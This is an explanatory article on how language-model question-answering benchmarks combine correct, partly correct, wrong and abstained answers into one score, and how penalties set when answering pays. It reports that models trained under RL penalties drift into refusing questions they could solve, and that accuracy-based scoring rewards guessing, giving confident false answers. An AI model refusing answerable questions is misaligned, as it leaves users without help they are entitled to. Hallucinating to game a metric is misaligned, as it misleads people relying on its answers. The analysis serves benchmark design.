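# Scoring correct, partly correct, wrong and refused answers with one number

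## What are the four kinds of answer, and why combine them into one number?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use it to measure how much a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, gets right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a well-known benchmark of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Since a model can word a right answer in many ways, a second language model, the grading model, usually compares each reply with the reference answer and puts it in a category. The benchmark's publisher then turns the counts into a score and ranks the models in a public table, or leaderboard.

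Much of the interest in these tests comes from hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different wrong dates. It could have replied that it did not know. Every scoring rule in this field sets how many points that reply should earn compared with a right or wrong date.

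### Four replies to one question

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering and other fields. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, is a company that tests AI models. The model under test has no search engine or other tools, and its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke (roughly, the heat that a given weight of it releases when it burns), in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues use it to illustrate their four categories:

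| Reply | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | Matches the reference answer |
| "25" | Partly correct | Accurate, but not at the level of detail the question asks for |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Wrong | Contradicts the reference answer |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table" | Abstention | Gives no answer |

A request for more context or an empty reply also counts as an abstention. The wrong answer in the table is about 13% too high, but its grade doesn't depend on the size of the error, so a reply of 2,800 would also be graded as wrong.

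Not every benchmark uses these four categories. SimpleQA has no partly correct category. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds "unknown" to SimpleQA's three grades, for cases where the grading model cannot determine whether the reply agrees with the reference answer. Its fourth category therefore reflects uncertainty in the grading rather than a kind of answer. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on current Australian clinical policy, gives no partial credit: every field of a structured reply must match the key. GAMUT, a benchmark for longer answers introduced in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), grades each reply on many separate checks, which can be partly met. In one of the paper's examples, a reply partly meets a check by giving the right genus but not the right species. There is no agreement on which answers should count as partly correct.

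There is much less dispute about keeping abstentions apart from wrong answers. The reason given in *AusClinBench* is that a system can pass a declined question on to a human, whereas a confident error gives no signal that anyone should step in. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, also prefers abstentions to wrong answers. But as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the December 2025 version only ranks the replies, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. To score and compare two models that differ in how often they give each kind of reply, someone also has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

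### From four shares to one score

Let C, P, W and A stand for the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly, partly correctly, wrongly and not at all. Every reply falls into exactly one category, so the four shares sum to 1. The penalised score is then

S = C + vP − λW

A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A partly correct answer earns the partial credit, v, which is normally between 0 and 1. A wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points, the wrong-answer penalty. S is the average number of points per question. It is 1 for a model that gets everything right, −λ for one that gets everything wrong, and 0 for one that refuses every question. Wei and colleagues proposed this kind of score for SimpleQA, without the partial credit. Examiners deducted marks for wrong answers in human tests long before that.

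Accuracy, the most common measure, is simply C. It is the penalised score with both v and λ set to zero, so using it is still a choice of weights. Under accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. OpenAI gives the example of asking a model for someone's birthday. A model that has no idea has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it says it doesn't know. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

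The penalty for wrong answers can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose models X and Y each face 100 questions, and neither gives any partly correct answers. X answers every question, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Y gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. X has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%. But with a penalty of 1, so that a wrong answer cancels a right one, X scores 60 − 40 = 20 points and Y scores 50 − 10 = 40.

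Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and was wrong on more than three questions in four, while GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the test.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score with a penalty of 1 (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (invented) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Y (invented) | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
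| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |

An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, by 4.6 points, even though it made 56 more errors per hundred questions. Few people who had to rely on the answers would choose it, but the table can't show which model is better for everyone, because the harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up figure for the load an elevator can carry.

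### What people want a single number for

A single number lets a leaderboard rank models. The four shares alone do not give a ranking unless the same model does best on all of them. Someone choosing a model for a product also has to weigh the shares against each other, even if they never write down how. Wei and colleagues report several figures for each model, but still think that a single number "can be of great utility, even if it is imperfect".

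Developers use the numbers too, and a poor choice of weights may do the most damage there. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout a model's development, as they select data, architectures and algorithms. If the headline figure is accuracy, as it usually is, a change that cuts errors but loses a few right answers makes the model look worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses the percentage of correct responses as its primary metric and reports how often each model declines to answer as a secondary one.

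Statisticians argued over whether to combine indicators into one number for country rankings well before language models existed. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two camps. The "aggregators" believe a single number can capture something real and attract attention from the press and policy makers that a list of separate indicators does not. The "non-aggregators" would stop at the list, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook takes neither side, but it warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in one dimension when its construction is not transparent.

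The four shares sum to 1, so three of them can vary independently, and the penalised score S reduces those three to one number. Models with different mixes of answers can therefore get the same score. With a penalty of 1, model Y's 40 points could also belong to a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, or to one that gets 40 right and abstains on the other 60. A student who checks every answer against a textbook might well want the first of these, while a pharmacist with no time to check would want the second.

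The same problem appears at the top of a current leaderboard. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of the benchmark, a different model led on each of three measures in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best Net Score, the benchmark's version of the penalised score, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all replies that were not fully correct), at 4%. If the formula in Jackson and colleagues' paper still holds, Net Score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the shares can be calculated from the published figures. In that case, Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and wrong on about 22%. Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%, and gave a partial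 answer or none on the remaining 37% or so. The two models differ in the same way as models X and Y, but both answered far more questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis also combines results from this benchmark with others in its broader Intelligence Index, which covers nine evaluations. According to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate another 5%. Artificial Analysis says the index is a more useful synthesis than any other existing metric, but grants that it may not apply directly to every use. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether a model ranked high because it knew more or because it made fewer errors.

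### Knowledge and calibration

Whether a model abstains on the right questions depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Wei and colleagues give the standard example of a perfectly calibrated model, which gets 75% of questions right when it states 75% confidence in its answers. The idea is older than language models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

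There are two common ways to measure a model's confidence. One is to ask for its best guess and a percentage stating how confident it is. The other is to ask the same question many times, 100 in Wei and colleagues' experiment, and treat the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. By both measures, the 2024 models were right more often when they were more confident, but their stated confidence was consistently too high.

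Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to bring an umbrella. OpenAI makes a similar point with the Māori language. Honesty may be easier for a small model that knows no Māori than for one that knows some, because the first can simply say it doesn't know, while the second has to work out how far to trust its own answer.

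Good calibration is also different from freedom from hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and gives every answer 0% confidence has no calibration error, although everything it tells the user is false. A model that is always right never hallucinates, but if it gives every answer 0% confidence, its calibration is as bad as possible.

Accuracy is not a clean measure of knowledge either, because it also depends on how often a model guesses when it is unsure. Suppose we instruct model Y to answer the 40 questions it had left unanswered, and one in four of its guesses is right. That adds 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, bringing its total to 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as model X's. X and Y could be the same model, with the same knowledge but different instructions about when to answer.

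## How does a penalty for wrong answers decide when it pays to refuse?

The wrong-answer penalty determines whether model Y should guess at the 40 questions it left unanswered, of which it would get 10 right and 30 wrong. With no penalty, guessing adds 10 points. With a penalty of 1, it lowers Y's total from 40 to 20. With a penalty of 1/3, the 30 errors cancel the points from the 10 right answers, so guessing leaves the total unchanged.

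### The break-even point

Let q be the probability that a reply is right, and leave partly correct answers aside for now. The reply earns 1 point with probability q and loses λ points with probability 1 − q, so on average it earns

q − λ(1 − q)

An abstention earns 0. Answering is the better choice when the expression above is greater than zero, which means that q(1 + λ) must be greater than λ, or

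q > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Below it abstaining earns more, and at exactly t the two choices are worth the same.

| Penalty (λ) | Threshold (t) | Average points from an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −1.00 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.00 |

Rearranging the formula gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold, λ = t/(1 − t), which is the odds of being right at that threshold. At 75% confidence a model can expect three right answers for every wrong one, so a wrong answer must lose three points for the model to break even. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives this formula but pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which looks like a misprint. The formula gives 3, and Kalai and colleagues use 3 in their 2026 paper. A penalty of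 2 has a threshold of two-thirds, so if someone copied those numbers into a prompt, a model that is 70% sure would gain a tenth of a point on average by answering, even though the stated threshold would require it to abstain.

The threshold rises quickly at first and then slowly. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 moves it from 0 to 0.5, but moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 means raising the penalty from 9 to 99. The expected gain from answering is (1 + λ)(q − t), where λ is the penalty, q is the chance of being correct and t is the threshold, so answering below the threshold by a given margin loses more points as the penalty rises. A model that answers when its chance is ten percentage points below the threshold loses 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1, and a full point with a penalty of 9.

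### Rewarding abstentions instead

Some tests, such as the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a contest series for US school students, give points for blanks instead of taking points away for wrong answers. According to the instructions in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AMC 10B Problems*, the 2025 AMC 10B has 25 questions with five options each. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer 0.

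Suppose one student gets 15 right and 10 wrong, while another gets 14 right and leaves 11 blank. The first scores 90 and the second 100.5. A penalty of 1/3 puts them in the same order, with about 11.7 points against 14, and it would do so for any two students. To see why, call the marks r for a right answer, a for a blank and w for a wrong one. The average mark per question is rC + aA + wW. Without partly correct answers, A equals 1 − C − W, and substituting that gives

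a + (r − a)(C − λW), where λ = (a − w)/(r − a)

The second bracket is the penalised score. The formula multiplies every candidate's penalised score by r − a and adds a, so the ranking stays the same as long as a right answer earns more than a blank. For the AMC, λ is 1.5/4.5, or 1/3, and the threshold is 25%. A blind guess among five options averages 1.2 points, less than the 1.5 for a blank. A student who can rule out one option is exactly at the threshold, and one who can rule out two should guess.

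The organisers have moved this threshold by changing only the reward for a blank. Art of Problem Solving notes that a blank on the AMC 12 earned 2.5 points in the years up to 2006. That amounts to a penalty of 5/7 and a threshold of about 42%, so a student who had narrowed a question down to three options did better to leave it blank than to guess. A student could also reach 100 points with 11 right answers and 14 blanks. The organisers cut the reward in 2007 to discourage students from leaving so many questions blank, and reaching 100 points now takes 14 right answers.

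Kalai and colleagues also prefer to reward abstentions, because they find that incentive easier to understand. They give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, guessing scores higher on average only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t turns the three marks into 1, 0 and −λ, where λ = t/(1 − t).

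A fourth mark, p, for partly correct answers adds a term vP to the second bracket, with v = (p − a)/(r − a). In a benchmark with four categories, therefore, only the choices of λ and v affect the ranking. The other two choices set the zero and the unit of the scale, as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit does for temperature.

The unit does matter when someone averages the score with results from other tests. At a threshold of 0.9, scores with an abstention reward run from 0 to 1, while the equivalent scores with an error penalty run from −9 to 1. The gap between any two models is ten times as large in the second form and would have ten times the influence on the average.

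### Correction for guessing

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies marking schemes from education to language models, traces "number right" scoring (one point per correct answer and nothing for anything else) to Kelly (1916). It cites Guilford (1936) for the complaint that this scoring encourages students to guess when they are unsure.

One remedy, known as negative marking or correction for guessing, is to deduct 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. A blind guess is right with probability 1/n, which adds 1/n points to its average score. It is wrong with probability (n − 1)/n, and multiplying that by the penalty gives an average loss of 1/n points. The average score for a blind guess is therefore zero, and the confidence threshold is 1/n, the probability that such a guess is right.

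The corrected score can also estimate how many answers a student knows. Suppose a student knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest. On average, the student gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Dividing the 30 by three gives 10, the likely number of lucky guesses, and subtracting those from 70 leaves 60. The estimate relies on the student either knowing an answer or having no idea. A student who can rule out one of the four options gains a ninth of a point per guess on average, so the exam still rewards guesses based on partial knowledge, which an examiner might well want.

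A marking scheme can look stricter than it is. An exam that gives 4 marks for a right answer and takes off 1 for a wrong one has a λ of 1/4, which is just enough to cancel the average gain from blind guessing among five options. If its questions have only four options, a blind guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average. From 1974 until the late 1980s, the AMC's predecessor gave 5 points for a right answer and 1 for a blank. Compared with a blank, a right answer gained 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, so λ was also 1/4. Its questions had five options, so blind guessing made no difference to the average score.

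Exam boards differ on whether to penalize wrong answers. OpenAI lists several exams that have used error penalties or equivalent credit for blanks, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE (entrance exams for engineering, medicine and postgraduate study) and, in earlier years, the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. College Board now tells AP students, in *Will I lose points if I answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly?*, that they lose no points for wrong answers and earn none for blanks, so a student who wants the highest score should answer every question.

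Correction for guessing is of little use for a benchmark with open questions. A birthday has 365 possible values, so the penalty would be 1/364 of a point, and a model that was 1% sure of a date should still give it. A benchmark designer who wants the model to refuse at 1% or 40% confidence needs another basis for choosing the penalty.

### Chow's rule

One reason to refuse is the cost of an error. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow for the "classic approach" of penalising errors to control abstention. Chow worked on pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of a classifier that may reject (decline to classify) an input.

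Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes and can pass any letter to a clerk. Misreading a postcode has a penalty of 1, using the clerk's time has a penalty of d, and a correct reading has none. If the machine has probability q of reading a postcode correctly, its expected penalty for sorting the letter itself is 1 − q, so it should do so when q is greater than 1 − d. If the penalty for a misreading is ten times the penalty for using the clerk's time, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%. The equivalent exam marks are 0 for a correct answer, −0.1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and the formula for λ gives 0.9/0.1, or 9.

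The arithmetic is the same as in an exam, but the penalty depends on the harm from a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, not on the number of options. It therefore also works for open questions, provided someone can say how much worse an error is than no answer. A penalty of 1 suits a user who would lose as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one. Kalai and colleagues consider the resulting 50% threshold "not uniformly appropriate", though arguably better than the threshold of zero that most benchmarks use.

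### Why accuracy never rewards an abstention

Under accuracy, λ is 0, so the threshold is 0, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove this for a test-taker with any beliefs about which reply is correct. The grader gives each reply 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. There are finitely many plausible replies, and at least one of them earns the point. The probabilities the test-taker assigns to them must therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. At least one reply then has an expected score above zero, which is higher than the score for abstaining.

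The proof, which OpenAI calls trivial, doesn't depend on how the model works or how much it knows. It also applies to a model with a search engine, which still gains by guessing whenever the search is inconclusive.

The proof doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and that varies a great deal. A model that picked random dates for 4,326 birthday questions, the number of questions in SimpleQA, would get about 12 right and raise its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. If it had a 25% chance on each question, answering them all would raise its accuracy by 25 points. Developers who optimise for accuracy therefore gain much more from answers that have a fair chance of being right than from blind guesses.

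The argument also holds only if abstentions earn no credit, which isn't true of every test. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, where "I don't know" is the listed answer to many questions. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

WildBench, the only evaluation in Kalai and colleagues' review that gave any credit for uncertainty, may discourage refusals even more than accuracy does. It uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues think a refusal might get 3 or 4 under its rubric, because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply with hallucinations might get 5 or 6. If a perfect reply earns 10, a refusal 4 and a fair but partly false reply 6, λ is (4 − 6)/(10 − 4), or −1/3, so the penalty becomes a bonus for errors. The model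 should then answer even when it is certain to get something wrong, as long as the grader would still call the reply fair.

### What the threshold takes for granted

The formula applies to a test-taker who knows the marking rule, knows q, and wants the highest possible average score. Exam instructions usually state the rule, but Kalai and colleagues point out that evaluators of language models have traditionally applied the penalty during scoring without telling the model. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but that is true under any positive penalty, so a model that abstains below 10% confidence and one that abstains below 90% both follow the instruction. OpenAI argues that if the threshold is unstated, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct, but if the threshold is stated, the same model could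 be best at every threshold. That depends on whether models adjust to a stated penalty, which Kalai and colleagues have tested.

Knowing q is harder. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right. With a penalty of 3, it should answer if it trusts its own estimate, expecting to gain 0.2 points per question, but it will lose 0.6. With a penalty of 1, the same overconfidence does no harm, because 60% and 80% are both above the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. For a language model, the equivalent might be a higher threshold in subjects where it tends to be overconfident.

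Some people also have goals other than the highest average score. Since the 2026–27 school year, 100 points on the AMC 10 has been enough to qualify for the next round. A student who is certain of 14 answers and leaves the other 11 blank gets 100.5, and one wrong guess would bring that down to 99. If qualifying is all that matters, the student shouldn't guess even at 90% confidence, although guessing raises the average score whenever confidence is above 25%. Even without a cutoff, a dislike of risk can lead people to leave a question blank when guessing would raise their average score.

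Training a model with this rule may not produce one that follows it either. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that earn more reward, with marks of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. They prove that the model drifts towards refusing everything under certain conditions. One is that answering every question would lose points on average. Another is that decisions on different questions share parameters, so what the model learns from questions it should refuse also affects how it treats questions it should answer. In their experiments, it took no more than ten training steps for models to stop answering questions they could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress.

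Che and colleagues also found that a common training method can change the threshold. The method samples a group of replies to each question and scales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Once the model refuses so often that a group contains at most one real answer, the scaling removes the size of the penalty and keeps only its sign. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so training pushes the model towards a threshold of 50% instead of 82%. To avoid this, they make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use.

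## Which formulas are in use, and how does each treat the same results?

Published benchmarks combine the shares of right, wrong and missing answers in two ways. Some give each kind of reply a fixed number of points and take the average, so the confidence threshold for answering rather than refusing is the same for every model. Others divide one share by another, which makes the threshold depend on how well the model is doing.

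### Fixed points: AA-Omniscience and CRAG

The main score of AA-Omniscience is 100(C − W). Jackson and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis renamed it Net Score in version 1.1. The penalty is 1 and the partial credit is 0, so answering "25" to the question about coal coke earns the same as "I don't know".

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The agent also revised questions that had more than one possible answer. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues then tried the questions on models from many laboratories to check that the questions were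 hard enough. They concede that GPT-5's wording might favour models from the same family.

The prompt names the topic, asks for the answer without an explanation, and invites the model to admit when it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies in the first version. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and a different grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version.

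A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, although no model came close. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. The researchers suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, and the confidence threshold would fall from 50% to 33%.

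*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same penalty but gives credit for partly correct answers. The benchmark tests systems that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). It has 4,409 questions on finance, sport, music, film and general topics. Each comes with up to 50 web pages, and the system can also query a simulated database of 2.6 million entities. Yang and colleagues estimate that the web pages contain the answer for 85% of the questions. They left the gap on purpose, to test whether a system answers "I don't know" when its search doesn't find the answer.

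Human graders sort the replies into four categories. A perfect answer earns 1 point, an acceptable one (useful, with minor errors that do no harm) 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. Yang and colleagues call the average "truthfulness". When language models do the grading, there are only three categories. Perfect and acceptable answers both count as accurate, so an acceptable answer earns 1 point instead of 0.5.

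The score of Microsoft's Copilot Pro depends on how much credit acceptable answers receive. Human graders judged 62.6% of its answers perfect, 11.7% acceptable and 17.9% incorrect, which gives a truthfulness of 50.6% with half credit for acceptable answers. With full credit the score would be 56.4%, and with no credit, as in AA-Omniscience, it would be 44.7%.

Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with and without documents, using automatic grading. Without documents, the model got 33.5% of the questions right and 13.5% wrong, and didn't answer the other 53%. With 50 web pages per question and the database, it got 43.6% right and 30.1% wrong. Its accuracy rose by ten points, but its truthfulness fell from 20.0% to 13.4%. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results, which led the model to make things up.

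On balance, the documents led GPT-4 Turbo to answer another 26.7% of the questions, but only about 38% of those extra answers were right. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, extra answers raise the score only if more than 50% of them are right, so these lowered it. Several of the other ratios in use would have improved with the same change.

### The F-score

SimpleQA's single number is a ratio. Wei and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that two people had independently answered the same way, and they estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty. The grading model ignores hedging, so it marks a right answer correct even when "but I'm not sure" follows it, and marks a wrong answer wrong however tentative the wording. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, their grades differed from the grading model's on two.

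They report two percentages for each model. One is accuracy, C. The other is correct given attempted, C/(C + W), the share of attempted questions that the model got right. The F-score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a correct-given-attempted rate of 80% and an accuracy of 19%, for instance, has an F-score of about 30%. Written out, the harmonic mean simplifies to

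F = 2C/(1 + C + W)

To find when a guess pays, suppose a model has c right and w wrong answers on a test of N questions. Its F-score is 2c/(N + c + w). Now it answers one more question, which it had left blank, with probability q of being right. The denominator grows by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the numerator grows by 2q on average, so the expected score is

(2c + 2q)/(N + c + w + 1)

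Adding 2q to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises it only if 2q is greater than the fraction itself. The fraction here is F, so the model gains by answering whenever

q > F/2

Since F can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%, and it falls as the model's score falls. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any answer that is more than 20% likely to be right, and one with an F-score of 10% gains from any that is more than 5% likely. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, describe it as an incentive to guess when the model is at least 50% sure. That is true but understates the incentive, especially for models with low scores.

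The same result was already known for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with well-calibrated probabilities gets its best F-score when its threshold is half that score. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short derivation by setting the slope of the F-score to zero. In question answering, if a calibrated model starts with its surest answer and works down, its expected F-score rises until the next answer's chance of being right drops to half the score, and then falls. Lipton and colleagues add that a classifier with no information should label every item as positive. Similarly, a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones does best by answering everything.

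Wei and colleagues write that a penalised score avoids this loophole but requires someone to choose a "somewhat arbitrary" penalty. Their results table reports the F-score, and so do later tests. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong reference answers, and kept the F-score as the main measure. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%, so any answer more than 27.8% likely to be right would have raised its expected score. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, also uses the F-score on this benchmark, on the grounds that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

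That description is fair, and it is possible to work out what an abstention is worth. If every question gets an answer or an abstention and none is partly correct, the formula for F rearranges to

F = C + (F/2)A

Each unanswered question therefore counts as half the model's own F-score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that was 0.278 of a right answer, equivalent to a fixed penalty of about 0.39 per wrong answer. For a model with an F-score of 10%, it is 0.05, and the equivalent penalty is about the same. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good would want both models to refuse far more often than is best for their F-scores.

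### Correct given attempted and c@1

Correct given attempted, used alone, has the opposite fault. One more answer raises it only if that answer is more likely to be right than the model's average attempt so far. A model that answered only the question it was surest of would probably score 100%, and no further answer could raise that score. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, reject it for this reason, and also point out that it treats a system as if it chose at random which questions to leave blank, when the measure is meant to reward systems that choose well.

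Peñas and Rodrigo ask what share of the unanswered questions should count as right. Counting none gives accuracy. Counting half gives C + A/2, which ranks systems in the same order as C − W, the AA-Omniscience formula. Counting the same share as the system got right among the questions it attempted gives correct given attempted. They also consider counting the share it got wrong among those it attempted, which would let a system score almost 100% by answering one question incorrectly and leaving the rest blank.

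Their objection to counting half is that the figure is arbitrary and gives every system the same credit for a blank, however badly it does on the questions it answers. Their own measure, c@1, uses the system's overall accuracy instead:

c@1 = C + C × A = C(1 + A)

Under c@1, a system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets 0. Peñas and Rodrigo illustrate the measure with two systems from a 2009 competition with 500 questions. One had 237 right answers, 156 wrong and 107 blank. The other had 236 right and 264 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 47%, but c@1 raises the first system's score to 58% and leaves the second's unchanged.

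The threshold follows from what happens when a system fills in one blank. It gives up the credit for that blank, which is C. If the answer is right, it gains a full point for the question, and because its accuracy has gone up, it also gains a little credit on every remaining blank. Together these are worth 1 + A. Answering therefore pays, on a test with many questions, when q(1 + A) is greater than C, or

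q > C/(1 + A)

This formula can be strict for a strong system. One that gets 90% right and leaves 10% blank must be more than 82% confident for a guess to raise its expected score, compared with 47% under the F-score. A weak system can still guess freely, since one that gets 5% right and leaves 75% blank needs only 3% confidence.

The GPT-4 Turbo results from CRAG show what these thresholds do in practice:

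| Measure | Confidence needed for an answer to pay, without documents (%) | Score without documents (%) | Score with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 33.5 | 43.6 |
| c@1 | 21.9 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| F-score | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.2 |
| Truthfulness (penalty of 1) | 50 | 20.0 | 13.4 |
| Correct given attempted | 71.3 | 71.3 | 59.2 |

About 38% of the extra answers were right, so the three measures with a threshold below 38% went up and the other two went down. Adding documents would therefore look like an improvement to a developer who reported the F-score and a decline to one who reported truthfulness.

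Peñas and Rodrigo tested whether their measure, c@1, is at least as dependable as the alternatives, using 44 sets of results from the 2009 competition. They repeatedly drew samples of 250 questions and checked how often two samples disagreed about which system was better. To be 95% confident of a difference, they needed a gap of 0.09 in c@1 or accuracy, and of 0.17 in C − W. But C − W runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of the other two, so the gaps are proportionally about the same and the test gives little reason to prefer any of the three measures.

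A fixed credit is arbitrary in the sense that someone has to choose it, and the case for c@1 rests on that complaint. But c@1 and the F-score also penalize errors, and their penalty shrinks as the system gets worse. A wrong date in a patient's file does the same harm whichever model supplied it, so it is hard to see why a model that knows less should be penalized less for the mistake. A fixed penalty at least gives every model the same threshold for answering, and readers who disagree with the number can change it.

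### The trap in the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience also has a separate leaderboard for the hallucination rate. Without partly correct answers, that rate is W/(W + A). Two invented models show how misleading it can be:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Both models make 10 errors, but the second also gives 80 right answers, while the first gives none. Even so, the second model's hallucination rate is five times as high. Someone reading the answers would conclude that the first model hallucinates more, because all 10 of its answers are false, compared with 10 of the second model's 90.

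The cause is the denominator, which leaves out right answers. As a model learns more, the denominator shrinks, and the same errors make up a larger share of it. The second model could cut its rate from 50% to 10% by refusing the 80 questions it answers correctly. No model can lower its hallucination rate by answering a question it would otherwise have left blank, because a wrong answer raises the numerator and a right one reduces the denominator. Accuracy differs in that a model can never raise it by abstaining.

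Jackson and colleagues define the rate as a measure of what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, and it suits that purpose. The second model did give wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right. But the rate is misleading when people read it as the share of answers that are false, or rank models by it without looking at accuracy. Models with different amounts of knowledge are also hard to compare, because the denominator contains different questions for each. For the second model, these are the 20 questions it found hardest, and its confidence on some of them may have been reasonable.

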